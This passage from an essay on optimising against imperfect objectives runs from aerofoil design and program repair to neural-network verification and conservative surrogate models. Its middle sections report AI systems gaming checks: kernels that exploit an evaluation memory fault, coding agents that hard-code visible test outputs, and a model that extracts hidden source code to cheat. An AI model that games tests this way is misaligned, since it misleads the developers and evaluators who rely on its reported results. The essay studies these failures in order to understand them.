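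He gives this as an informal argument, but a short calculation supports it. Suppose the value is the number of nails plus a measure of how good their size is, V = N + S, and the factory has d settings to adjust. Let g be the gradient of N, which lists how fast each setting raises the number, and let h be the gradient of S. If the program changes the settings by a small step εg, the value changes by about

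ε(|g|² + g·h).

The first term is always positive. If the entries of g and h are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one, the first term averages d, while the second averages zero with a standard deviation of √d. With 100 settings, the first term is about 100 and the second has a standard deviation of 10, so a step would be harmful only if the second term were about ten standard deviations from zero.

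A factory that people have already tuned is a different matter. They will have made every change that improves one measure without spoiling another, because nobody argues against a free improvement. The factory is then at a *Pareto optimum*, where any gain on one measure costs something on another. With two measures, the gradients at such a point normally lie in exactly opposite directions, so that h = −cg for some positive number c. (Otherwise some small step would improve both.) The change in value is now

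ε(1 − c)|g|²,

which is a gain if c is below 1 and a loss if it is above 1. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism makes too few nails, so c starts below 1 and chasing numbers helps for a while. If the managers keep going, c passes 1 and they start to do harm.

The website started at a Pareto optimum too, since it was using all its resources. At the start, gaining one unit on a listed attribute meant giving up a seventh of a unit on an unlisted one. At the peak the loss was one unit, and in the third row of the table it was seven. If the site had instead started with 1 on each listed attribute and only 3 on each of the others, its true value would have been 8. The program could then have raised the listed pair to 6.4 each without changing the others, for a true value of 18.8. Even if it had continued to the end, the final true value of 14.1 would have been higher than the original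 8.

A crude objective can be quite safe for improving a bad design but dangerous when the design is already good. This is a problem for engineers, who tend to start from designs that others have refined for years.

### One operating condition

*Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes Drela's attempt to improve an aerofoil (the cross-section of a wing) that he had designed by traditional methods for Daedalus, a human-powered aircraft. The objective was to minimise drag at one lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift a wing gives for its size and airspeed.

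With no constraints on the shape, the program soon produced an aerofoil too thin to exist. Drela found suitable constraints only after several attempts. These constraints fixed the thickness in two places, the angles of the front and back edges, and the wing's tendency to twist, which would otherwise have required a heavier structure. The program then cut the drag by 13%.

When Drela calculated the drag at other lift coefficients, most of the benefit disappeared. On this kind of wing, the airflow separates from the surface and then reattaches, leaving a pocket of stagnant air, and the mixing there causes drag. The program had raised a small bump that filled the pocket. But the pocket moves when the lift changes, so the bump ends up in the wrong place. At lower lift, the air separated from the bump and formed an even bigger pocket, and at higher lift the wing stalled sooner. As Drela gave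 the program more shape variables, the range of lift coefficients in which the new aerofoil was better shrank almost to nothing.

Drela attributed the problem to "the formulation of the optimization problem itself". The simulator was not at fault, because the problem appeared when he ran the same simulator at other lift coefficients. He then added more operating points, which are the lift coefficients at which the objective counts drag.

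| Operating points in the objective | Free shape variables needed for the result to settle | Bumps on the aerofoil |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 2 |
| 6 | 90 | 6 |

Each bump was in the right place for one operating point. The two-point aerofoil was still worse in practice than the original. The six-point version seemed slightly better over the lower part of the range, though its shape would have been hard to build. Drela doubted that even the most experienced aerodynamicist could have foreseen six bumps.

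He concluded that the number of operating points has to grow in proportion to the number of shape variables. Extra variables let the program make smaller features, and each small feature needs a test condition close enough to reveal how it hurts performance. Similarly, a curve with forty adjustable coefficients can pass through six points exactly and go anywhere in between. Jakobi varied the conditions in his robot simulator at random for a related reason. However, each added operating point needs its own airflow calculation, so a program with great freedom over the shape takes a lot of computation to control.

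Drela's second aerofoil was the RAE-2822, a shape for flight near the speed of sound, and he set a constraint requiring a certain thickness at one point along it. The program cut the drag by 40% and kept the thickness at that point, but it thinned the rest of the region where a jet's wing needs depth for its main structural box. Drela replaced the constraint with a limit on how much that whole region would strain in bending. This restored the thickness, but the new shape had an unwanted deep hollow in its underside. With four speeds in the objective instead of one, the program produced what he called an attractive improvement on the original, apart from a few details such as the hollow. He found that optimisation still involves trial and error, except that the engineer now revises the objective and constraints instead of the shape.

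### Passing the tests

Software developers usually judge a program by running it on a set of tests. The program has to work on every input, and the tests cover only some of them, so each test is like one of Drela's operating points. (A proof checker can cover all inputs at once, but someone has to state the wanted property exactly.)

GenProg, a system for repairing faulty programs, uses such tests as its objective. It makes small edits to the code by evolutionary search and accepts a patch if the edited program passes every test. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large, widely used programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the 414 patches behind that claim. Only 110 gave the right output on all the tests, and only five of those were correct. Those five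 repaired two of the 105 defects.

The system had accepted the 304 failing patches because of how it ran the tests. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program finished without reporting an error but did not check the image. GenProg accepted 137 faulty libtiff patches. For the programming language PHP, the test script was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script in a way that the system counted as a pass.

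The other incorrect patches passed tests that worked as intended. Of the 110 patches, 104 only deleted part of the program. Suppose a safety check sometimes rejects harmless input, and a test exposes this. If no other test contains input that the check should reject, deleting the whole check passes every test. One such patch removed a check in libtiff, restoring a security hole that could let an attacker run code remotely. Qi and colleagues wrote a program called Kali that can only delete code. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

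They then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained hardly any correct patches. The search space of another repair system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, and only three of those patches were also in GenProg's. The better objective stopped GenProg from returning bad patches, but GenProg still couldn't find correct patches that were missing from its search space. The tests may also have given the search too little guidance, since the broken program typically failed just one test and a patch got no partial credit for coming close.

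Qi and colleagues point out that the same tests may serve human developers well. A developer who wants the program to work would not delete the feature she is repairing, just as an engineer designing a bracket would not draw a strut as thin as a pencil.

### Fast programs that do nothing

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced its "AI CUDA Engineer", which used language models and evolutionary search to write *kernels*, small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company claimed speeds 10 to 100 times those of PyTorch, a standard software library. Outside analysts could not reproduce the results. Sakana then admitted that the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the check for correct answers.

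*KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes how a fault of this type works. The lab created KernelBench, a set of tasks for comparing such kernels. A kernel that does nothing can pass because the evaluation code reads the output from reused memory, where the right answer may be left over from an earlier calculation. The objective was to run as fast as possible while giving correct answers. Without a working check on the answers, a search for speed will favor kernels that exploit the fault, because a kernel that does the calculation can't be as fast as one that does no work.

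Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that pass KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces stricter tests. The original archive of about 30,000 kernels still needs careful handling. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it for comparison, reviewing the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 problems and moving on to the next fastest if that kernel gamed the test or only called PyTorch.

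### Coding agents in 2026

Language models now write whole programs as *coding agents*, which edit files, run tests and revise their work with little supervision. They often produce more code than anyone can read, so developers have to rely on the tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this reliance can mislead, using 30 tasks that ranged from a small data-format reader to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, such as sorting or joining database tables. Hidden tests combined those features in ways that were part of the written requirements, so a program that met the requirements would pass both sets.

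The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on the search method. The gap tended to be wider in larger projects. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More capable models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them.

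In one run, the task was to write a compiler, which translates source code into a program that a computer can run. Early in the search, an agent wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later, it produced a 2,900-line table that listed the expected output for each visible test. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search returned the table because it ranked designs only by their visible score.

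Such blatant cases were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and never made them work together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that failing hidden tests after passing visible ones does not by itself prove *reward hacking* (earning a high reward by an unintended route), because the program may have ordinary bugs. The distinction matters to someone studying the agent's behaviour, but in both cases the visible score misleads a developer deciding whether to use the program.

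Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but it widened the gap on the compiler by 25 points and made little difference on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that extra tests help when an agent could do the work but had no incentive to, and can backfire when the work is too hard for it. More search didn't reliably close the gap either, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

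The verifiers used to compare agents have faults as well. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks for agents. Leading models given only the task description could pass 323 of them, or 16%, by exploiting the verifier. This shows what models can do when they try, but is weak evidence of how often they do it unprompted. Training may make exploits more common, as Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised their rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Such rates are hard to measure because researchers can only count the exploits they recognise. To address this, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants leaked solutions and tests where any use of them leaves a clear record. Agents may still find exploits that nobody planted, so its rates are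 lower bounds.

Test exploitation can also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported detecting a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up (METR, 2026). It counted as cheating any attempt to do better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

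| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows, but the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting the cheating attempts as successes means trusting the automatic score. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

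METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. Some of those scores came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR said the review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes a model's instructions and the exact wording of a task can affect how often the model cheats, so a different evaluator might have found a different rate for the same model.

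## Why the score cannot be checked on every design

The strongest guarantee against a misleading score is a limit on how much it can overestimate any design in the search space. To get that guarantee, an engineer has to compare the score with the true value of every design, which is impossible for most search spaces.

### Counting

A design with 100 yes-or-no choices, such as whether each of 100 cells holds metal, has 2^100 variants, or about 1.27 × 10^30. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Extra computers help very little, because each further choice doubles the work. In a year, one such computer could check every variant of a design with 54 choices, and a million computers could do the same for a design with 74.

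Few engineers have the computing power to check a billion designs a second. A full simulation in *WingBench* takes 30 core-hours, so a million processor cores could simulate about 290 million wings in a year, enough to cover every combination of 28 yes-or-no design choices. Those simulations would only check a surrogate against the simulator, and checking the simulator against reality would require building the wings.

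Even a single design can pose the same problem if it has to work in many conditions. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so a developer can't try them all.

### Random tests

Engineers therefore test a sample. Suppose the score overestimates a fraction p of the designs by more than the engineer can accept. If she draws n designs at random and compares each score with the true value, she finds none of these errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When n is large and p is 3/n, this probability is about e⁻³, or 5%. If n random tests find no errors, she can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. For a million tests, that is about 3 in a million.

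In a space of 1.27 × 10^30 designs, this bound still allows nearly 4 × 10^24 faulty ones. That hardly matters to someone who picks a design at random, but an optimiser picks by score. Suppose one design in ten million is faulty and the faulty designs score highest. A million random tests would miss them all about 90% of the time, but a strong enough search would still return one.

The engineer can adapt the bound to a search that draws n designs at random and keeps the best. The search can return a faulty design only if it draws at least one, which happens with probability at most np. After N clean tests, np is at most about 3n/N. Keeping this below 1% takes 300 clean tests for every design the search compares, or 300,000 for a search of a thousand designs. If she could measure the true value of that many designs, she would do better to pick the best of them and ignore the score.

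No such correction works for gradient ascent, because it can return designs that random sampling would almost never draw. Testing the straight-line surrogate described earlier at any number of points between 0 and 0.5 would not have exposed its error at x = 3.

### Very high reliability

Aircraft engineers face a similar limit when a failure could kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement that a control system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10^10 hours before it failed. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

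Developers usually fix bugs as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend in failure rate during debugging could justify a claim of very high reliability. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, a program handling ten inputs a second would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years, because the only bugs left in a very reliable program are ones that rarely cause a failure.

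Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

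Testing may not reveal such a dependence. Suppose each version fails once every 100,000 hours and two fail together once every 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate 3 joint failures per 10 billion hours, which is more than 300 times too low. She would make the same mistake if she ran two simulators with similar weaknesses and multiplied their error rates.

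These figures depend on how often the system runs and how fast people can test it. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A design program that returns one design a day runs just as rarely, but testing a bracket takes much longer than a tenth of a second. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that people can scientifically justify claims of only relatively modest reliability. Modest reliability is enough for many products.

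### Covering every case with a proof

A proof can cover infinitely many cases if they share some structure. For example, the force needed to buckle a solid round rod rises with the fourth power of its diameter. In the two-rod bracket, that force equals the load on the lower rod at a diameter of about 8.5 mm, so any thicker rod is safe from buckling and doesn't need its own test.

The same kind of reasoning works for programs. Suppose a program sorts a list by inserting each item in turn into the right place among those already sorted. A single item is always in order. If the first k items are in order, inserting the next one correctly leaves k + 1 items in order. The program therefore works for lists of any length, including lists longer than anyone will ever test.

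No method can check the behavior of every program. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether a program eventually stops. If such a decider existed, a program could run the decider on its own code and then do the opposite of the decider's answer, making that answer wrong. Henry Rice later extended the result to any question about what a program computes, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

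Automated design can still work under this limit, because a verifier can return "unknown" and an engineer can accept only programs that come with a proof. She will reject some correct programs, but that matters little if at least one excellent program remains.

### Proofs about neural networks

An ordinary feed-forward neural network always finishes its calculation, so Turing's result doesn't rule out a complete verifier. The difficulty is the amount of computation that verification requires. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual method, which calculates a range that must contain each output for all permitted inputs.

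In one of their examples, x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂. The simplest version of the method gives a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, so z must lie between −4 and 4. This short calculation covers infinitely many inputs. But z equals 2x₁, so it actually lies between −2 and 2. The calculated range is too wide because the method ignores the fact that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

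Suppose the engineer needs to know that z never exceeds 3. The range of −4 to 4 is too wide to prove this, so the verifier splits the range of x₂ at 0. If x₂ is between 0 and 1, then y₁ is between −1 and 2, y₂ is between −2 and 1, and z is at most 3. The same limit holds when x₂ is between −1 and 0, which completes the proof.

Repeated splitting can again produce too many cases to check. Many networks use *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. A verifier can split on whether a unit's input is positive or negative, but 100 undecided units could require 2^100 cases. Good verifiers rule out most cases early, but not always. Vorobyov and Ilyushin cite a proof that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, so every known complete method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

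Memory is also a limit, because the verifier has to store the network's weights and the matrices for its bounds, usually on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing this data between two processors. The first halved the peak memory but used cruder ranges for some layers. Its bounds matched the single-processor bounds almost exactly for a small network with two hidden layers, but were off by more than 700 for one with six. Bounds that wide were still correct but would prove very little. The second saved less memory but kept the bounds identical, and they used it to complete a proof for a large image classifier from a set of benchmark networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

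Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists the networks that teams tried to verify that year (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a flight controller | 275 | The controlled system is stable within a given region |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel value shifts by up to 1/255 |
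| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after small changes, from one pixel to all of them |

Teams tried to verify each network in this list but did not necessarily prove anything about it. The vision transformers have only two or three layers because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The largest network in the list has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter reward model used in the overoptimisation experiments.

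Most of these properties are also local, so a proof about one photograph covers only small changes to that photograph. An optimiser that makes large changes soon leaves the region the proof covers.

A proof about a network can also fail to hold for the software that runs it. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers round every result, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. If an output lies very close to the limit, rounding can push it across. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for this, but then one team could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample that was valid only within the tolerance, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample can overrule a proof only if it satisfies the exact conditions on a fixed reference system. Ladner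 and colleagues call the new rule a compromise, because borderline cases still depend on details of the calculation.

### A verified compiler

*CompCert*, a compiler for the programming language C, is the best evidence of what proof can achieve in practical software. Its developers proved that the compiled code behaves as the source code requires, and they used a program to check each step of the proof. The theorem applies whenever compilation succeeds and the source program does nothing that C leaves undefined.

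Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert alongside ten other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that avoid the 191 kinds of behaviour the C standard leaves undefined, so every program should have a single meaning. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and looked for differences in their output. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

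CompCert's bugs lay outside its proof. Six wrong-code bugs came from the unverified front end, which reads the source code. In one, the compiler mishandled a comparison between −1 and a value of 0 or 1. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The compiler produced numbers that were too big, but the assembler, which runs next, caught them.

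Yang and colleagues used Csmith to test compilers and found bugs in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert, whose proof covers those stages. After about six processor-years of testing, CompCert's early 2011 development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors. Testing alone could not have shown that no such errors existed, but it showed which parts of the system the proof did not cover.

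*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything that has to be right for CompCert's theorem to hold in practice. None of the known bugs were in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. The program that checks the proofs has had about one critical bug a year, but Monniaux and Boulmé think these bugs are very unlikely to lead anyone to prove something false by accident.

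One version of CompCert had a correct proof about an incorrect model. It targets a processor that can attempt to read from memory before it knows whether the address is valid. According to the manual, an invalid read returns zero, and the formal model assumed this. But the processor allows access to a whole page of memory, even if the program owns only part of it. CompCert treats a read just past the program's own block as invalid, while the processor treats it as valid and returns whatever is stored there. The proofs still succeeded because they relied on the model, and checking a proof cannot reveal that its model of the hardware is wrong.

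### Nothing to compare with

Both tests and proofs need a standard for a correct result. Butler and Finelli note that testers have to judge each answer as well as run the program, which often makes a test much slower than normal use. Csmith has no correct outputs to check its random programs against, so it takes a majority vote among compilers. If two agree and a third differs, the third is probably wrong. Although errors overlapped between the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways.

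The vote works because every C compiler is supposed to follow the same written standard. An engineer can compare several simulators in a similar way, since they all describe the same physical world, but she can't reliably check an objective by comparing it with others. Two colleagues asked to define a good bracket might both choose stiffness and low weight and both forget that it mustn't cover the wall socket, so their objectives would agree even though both were wrong.

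Proof has the same limitation, because it needs a formal statement of what people want. If a sorting program is required only to produce output that is in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement, so it must also state that the output contains the same items as the input. CompCert's theorem covers only successful compilations, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it too. According to a comment on Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, Csmith found cases where later versions of CompCert stopped with an internal error. Those cases mattered to users, even though they did not contradict the theorem.

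Formal statements are harder to write for social goals. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the example of a network that assigns credit or jobs, which is fair if it doesn't use sensitive features. One way to formalise this is to require that changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity never changes the result. A verifier could try to prove that, but a network could meet this requirement and still discriminate by postcode.

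Checking the score U against the true value V requires a way to find out V. The owner of a bracket can have it built, load it and see whether she likes it. If she tested one bracket every working day, 12 years without a fault would show only that the fault rate is below one in a thousand. She may also approve a faulty design because she hasn't yet noticed what is wrong with it.

### Trust through understanding

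In *Search versus design*, Flint argues that people trust a complicated object because they understand how it works. He imagines training a neural network to sort lists of whole numbers. This task is ideal for testing because a computer can generate unlimited examples and check every answer. But even if the network passed every test, Flint would not deploy it where a single mistake would kill many people. The tests would have covered lists only up to some length and numbers only up to some size, and he would not know how the network behaves beyond those limits. He would want to take the network apart and work out what each piece does.

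Human engineers make this easier by alternating between *construction*, where they put parts together until something works, and *factorisation*, where they reorganise the result into parts that each have a simple and accurate description. A programmer can use a database by thinking of rows and tables, without knowing how the computer stores them. According to Flint, the American aviation regulator relies on similar descriptions when it approves an aircraft, examining how each subsystem works as well as test results. He argues that a search is construction without factorisation. Most designs that score well are hard to understand, and nothing in the search favours those that are easier to understand.

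Dividing a design into parts can greatly reduce the number of checks. If 100 yes-or-no choices fall into ten separate parts with ten choices each, an engineer needs only 10 × 2^10, or 10,240, checks instead of 1.27 × 10^30. This works only if the parts affect one another in no way that their descriptions leave out. Thompson's evolved circuit would have failed this condition because it needed cells that were not wired to the rest of it.

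Understanding a design can also reveal problems that the objective leaves out. An engineer who sees why a design works may notice that it blocks the socket, even if nobody had thought to mention the socket. Such problems are harder to recognise in an unfamiliar design. One reader of Flint's post remarked that Isaac Newton could have learned little from a pile of smartphones, even though people designed them. Much of an engineer's understanding comes from documents and similar designs she already knows.

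Flint would like researchers to automate factorisation as well, so that computers produce designs that people can understand. He doubts that simply searching for pairs of designs and explanations would work, because the search could not check whether an explanation was true. Scoring explanations by how convincing people found them would favour those that were more convincing than accurate.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the sorting example. He would choose the network over a human if it had passed several million tests on the kind of lists it would be given in use. He would prefer, though, to avoid building a system in which one wrong output is catastrophic. Nuclear plants and factories depend on fallible people, and engineers design them with this in mind. He thought the example was persuasive because it set an artificial requirement that rarely applies, even to advanced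 AI.

Flint agreed that the requirement was unrealistic, but said that some conditions must hold at every step, such as never pushing the Earth's temperature outside the range people can survive. Shah replied that an AI system would be unlikely to do this by accident, just as people don't accidentally jump into volcanoes. He would therefore worry more about whether its motives might change in unusual circumstances than about each individual output. He accepted that the standard should rise as AI systems make more of the decisions.

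Shah's objection is convincing for most software. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) describes a similar dispute over whether the bugs found by tools such as Csmith are worth fixing, and considers the doubt reasonable for non-critical programs, where some unreliability is acceptable in exchange for cheaper development. But Shah assumed that the network would receive the same kinds of list in use as in testing. A strong search breaks that assumption by returning designs unlike those in the test sample. An engineer can still tolerate a few failures if she measures how often the returned designs fail and can replace the bad ones. She could not do this with Wentworth's fusion generator, because nobody could recall its plans.

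## Using an imperfect specification

An engineer who can't check every score can still get good designs from a search. She can limit the search so that it rarely reaches designs with unreliable scores, or she can let it run freely, test the design it returns and correct the specification if the design performs poorly. If she can't test new designs, she can only limit the search.

### Staying near known designs

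The simplest limit is a smaller search space. In an earlier example, an engineer fitted a straight line to measured designs between 0 and 0.5, and the search used that line to choose x = 3, where the true value is −69. If she caps x at 1, the same search returns the best design in the whole space, with a true value of 3. Any cap between 0.5 and about 1.37 gives a better design than the best one she has measured, which is worth 1.94. A cap of 2 gives a design worth −8. She can't tell from her measurements where to set the cap, because the line fits them almost perfectly.

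A penalty is less rigid than a cap. The program maximises U(x) − λd(x)², where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest measured design and λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the straight line, the search stops at x = 0.5 + 3.9/(2λ). With λ = 1 it returns x = 2.45, worth −26. With λ = 3.9 it returns the best design, and with λ = 100 it returns a design very close to the data, worth 2.0. A high enough score can outweigh any fixed penalty, which helps if the design really is that good but does harm if the score comes from a large fault.

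The engineer also has to choose how to measure distance. In the example where every measured design had two equal dimensions, the search returned a design with dimensions of 10 and 0. A distance calculated separately for each dimension would not penalise this design, since 10 and 0 are both within the usual range.

### Conservative objective models

A program can also build the penalty into the surrogate model during training. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, do this by finding designs that the surrogate probably overrates and lowering its predictions for them. The program starts from measured designs and moves each one uphill on the current surrogate for 50 steps of gradient ascent. It then adjusts the surrogate f to minimise

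α(E_μ[f(x)] − E_D[f(x)]) + ½E_D[(f(x) − y)²].

Here E_D is an average over the measured designs, y is a design's measured value, and E_μ is an average over the designs at the end of the climbs. The last term is the usual squared error. The E_μ term lowers the predictions for the climbed designs, and the −E_D term raises those for the measured designs, so the predictions don't fall everywhere. The program repeats both steps throughout training. The final search starts from the best measured design and also takes 50 steps, which keeps it roughly within the region where training has made the surrogate's predictions conservative.

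The straight-line example shows the effect of α. Suppose each step of the climb moves a design by 0.02 times the slope w, so that 50 steps move it by w. If the program treats the climbed designs as fixed while it adjusts the line, the derivative of the penalty with respect to the slope is αw. The derivative of the squared-error term is (w − 3.9)/48, because measured designs spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 have a variance of 1/48. The two add up to zero when

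w = 3.9/(1 + 48α).

| α | Slope of the line | Returned design, x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 3 | 11.7 | −69 |
| 0.02 | 1.99 | 2.49 | 5.4 | −28 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

With α = 0.1, the search finds a design better than any in the data, and the surrogate underestimates its performance. A much smaller α still allows a disastrous overestimate, while a larger one keeps the search close to the data. The engineer can't choose α by the usual check of accuracy on held-out designs, because the error there is smallest at α = 0, the worst setting in the table.

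Trabucco and colleagues rescale the values in each task and limit how far the average prediction for climbed designs may exceed the average prediction for measured ones. The program then adjusts α to meet this limit, so they don't have to set it by hand. They use a limit of 0.5 for all tasks with continuous variables and 2 for all tasks with discrete ones.

They also prove that if α is large enough, the surrogate's average prediction for the climbed designs is no higher than their average true value:

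E_μ[f(x)] ≤ E_μ[V(x)].

This lower bound applies to the average, so the surrogate may still overrate individual designs. The proof uses an idealised model of neural networks and assumes a limit on how fast the true value can change between nearby designs. A bracket breaks this assumption when one of its rods becomes just thin enough to buckle, because the bracket's value suddenly drops to zero. The bound doesn't guarantee a good result. A surrogate that rated every climbed design as worthless would satisfy it, but the search would never move beyond the designs in the data.

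### The benchmark results

Trabucco and colleagues compared their method with nine others on seven design tasks, including superconductors, robot bodies, DNA sequences and a hopping robot's controller with 5,126 adjustable numbers. Two of the other methods used an *ensemble*, a group of surrogates trained for the same task, and adjusted designs to raise either the lowest or the average of the surrogates' predictions.

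| Search method | Average normalised score | Tasks with a result at or near the best |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on one surrogate | 0.750 | 3 of 7 |
| Gradient ascent on the lowest prediction in an ensemble | 0.829 | 3 of 7 |
| Gradient ascent on the average prediction of an ensemble | 0.852 | 2 of 7 |
| Conservative objective model | 0.985 | 4 of 7 |

The conservative model was the only method to beat the best design in the data on every task. On one robot-body task, ordinary gradient ascent returned designs that scored only 0.293, although the data contained one that scored 0.565. On the hopping robot, the conservative model scored about 1.3 times as much as the best earlier method. On a task with short DNA sequences, however, it scored lower than ordinary gradient ascent, at 0.945 compared with 0.977.

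These scores are better than an engineer could expect in practice. Each method returned 128 designs, and the researchers evaluated all of them and reported the best. Someone who could build only one design might do much worse.

The evaluations are not always reliable. In three of the seven tasks, the "true" value came from another learned model, and Kim and colleagues warn in their 2025 review that a search may exploit such models too. They also consider the short-DNA task too easy to distinguish good methods from simple ones. The remaining three tasks used robot simulators, and Trabucco and colleagues reported clear gains on all three, so the main result probably isn't an artefact of the learned evaluators.

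### What later methods changed

Later researchers also trained surrogates with the search in mind, but changed what the training rewards. Some methods in the review train the surrogate to be smooth, so that small changes in a design or in the network's weights have little effect on its prediction. Another trains it to give mediocre predictions for designs very different from the data.

Other methods train the surrogate to rank designs correctly instead of predicting their exact values. If three designs are worth 10, 20 and 30, predictions of 1, 2 and 3 have a large squared error but still lead a search to the best one. Kim and colleagues report that these ranking methods are more robust than ordinary squared-error training. But a surrogate that ranks the measured designs correctly may still rank designs outside the data incorrectly. The straight line ranks every design between 0 and 0.5 correctly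 and still leads the search to x = 3.

One method is to train a second model to distinguish measured designs from those the search has produced. The engineer can use that model's confidence to decide when to stop, because if the two are easy to tell apart, the search has probably gone too far.

Another approach splits the surrogate into smaller functions that each depend on a few variables. If ten variables can each take ten values, there are 10^10 combinations, too many to cover with data. If the true value is a sum of five functions of two variables each, there are only 500 combinations to learn. The surrogate will be wrong if the effect of one variable depends on a variable in another group.

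Kim and colleagues conclude that current methods for estimating a surrogate's uncertainty, including ensembles, are still not a robust solution. They add that benchmarks often don't show whether a method did well because of a better surrogate, a better search or luck.

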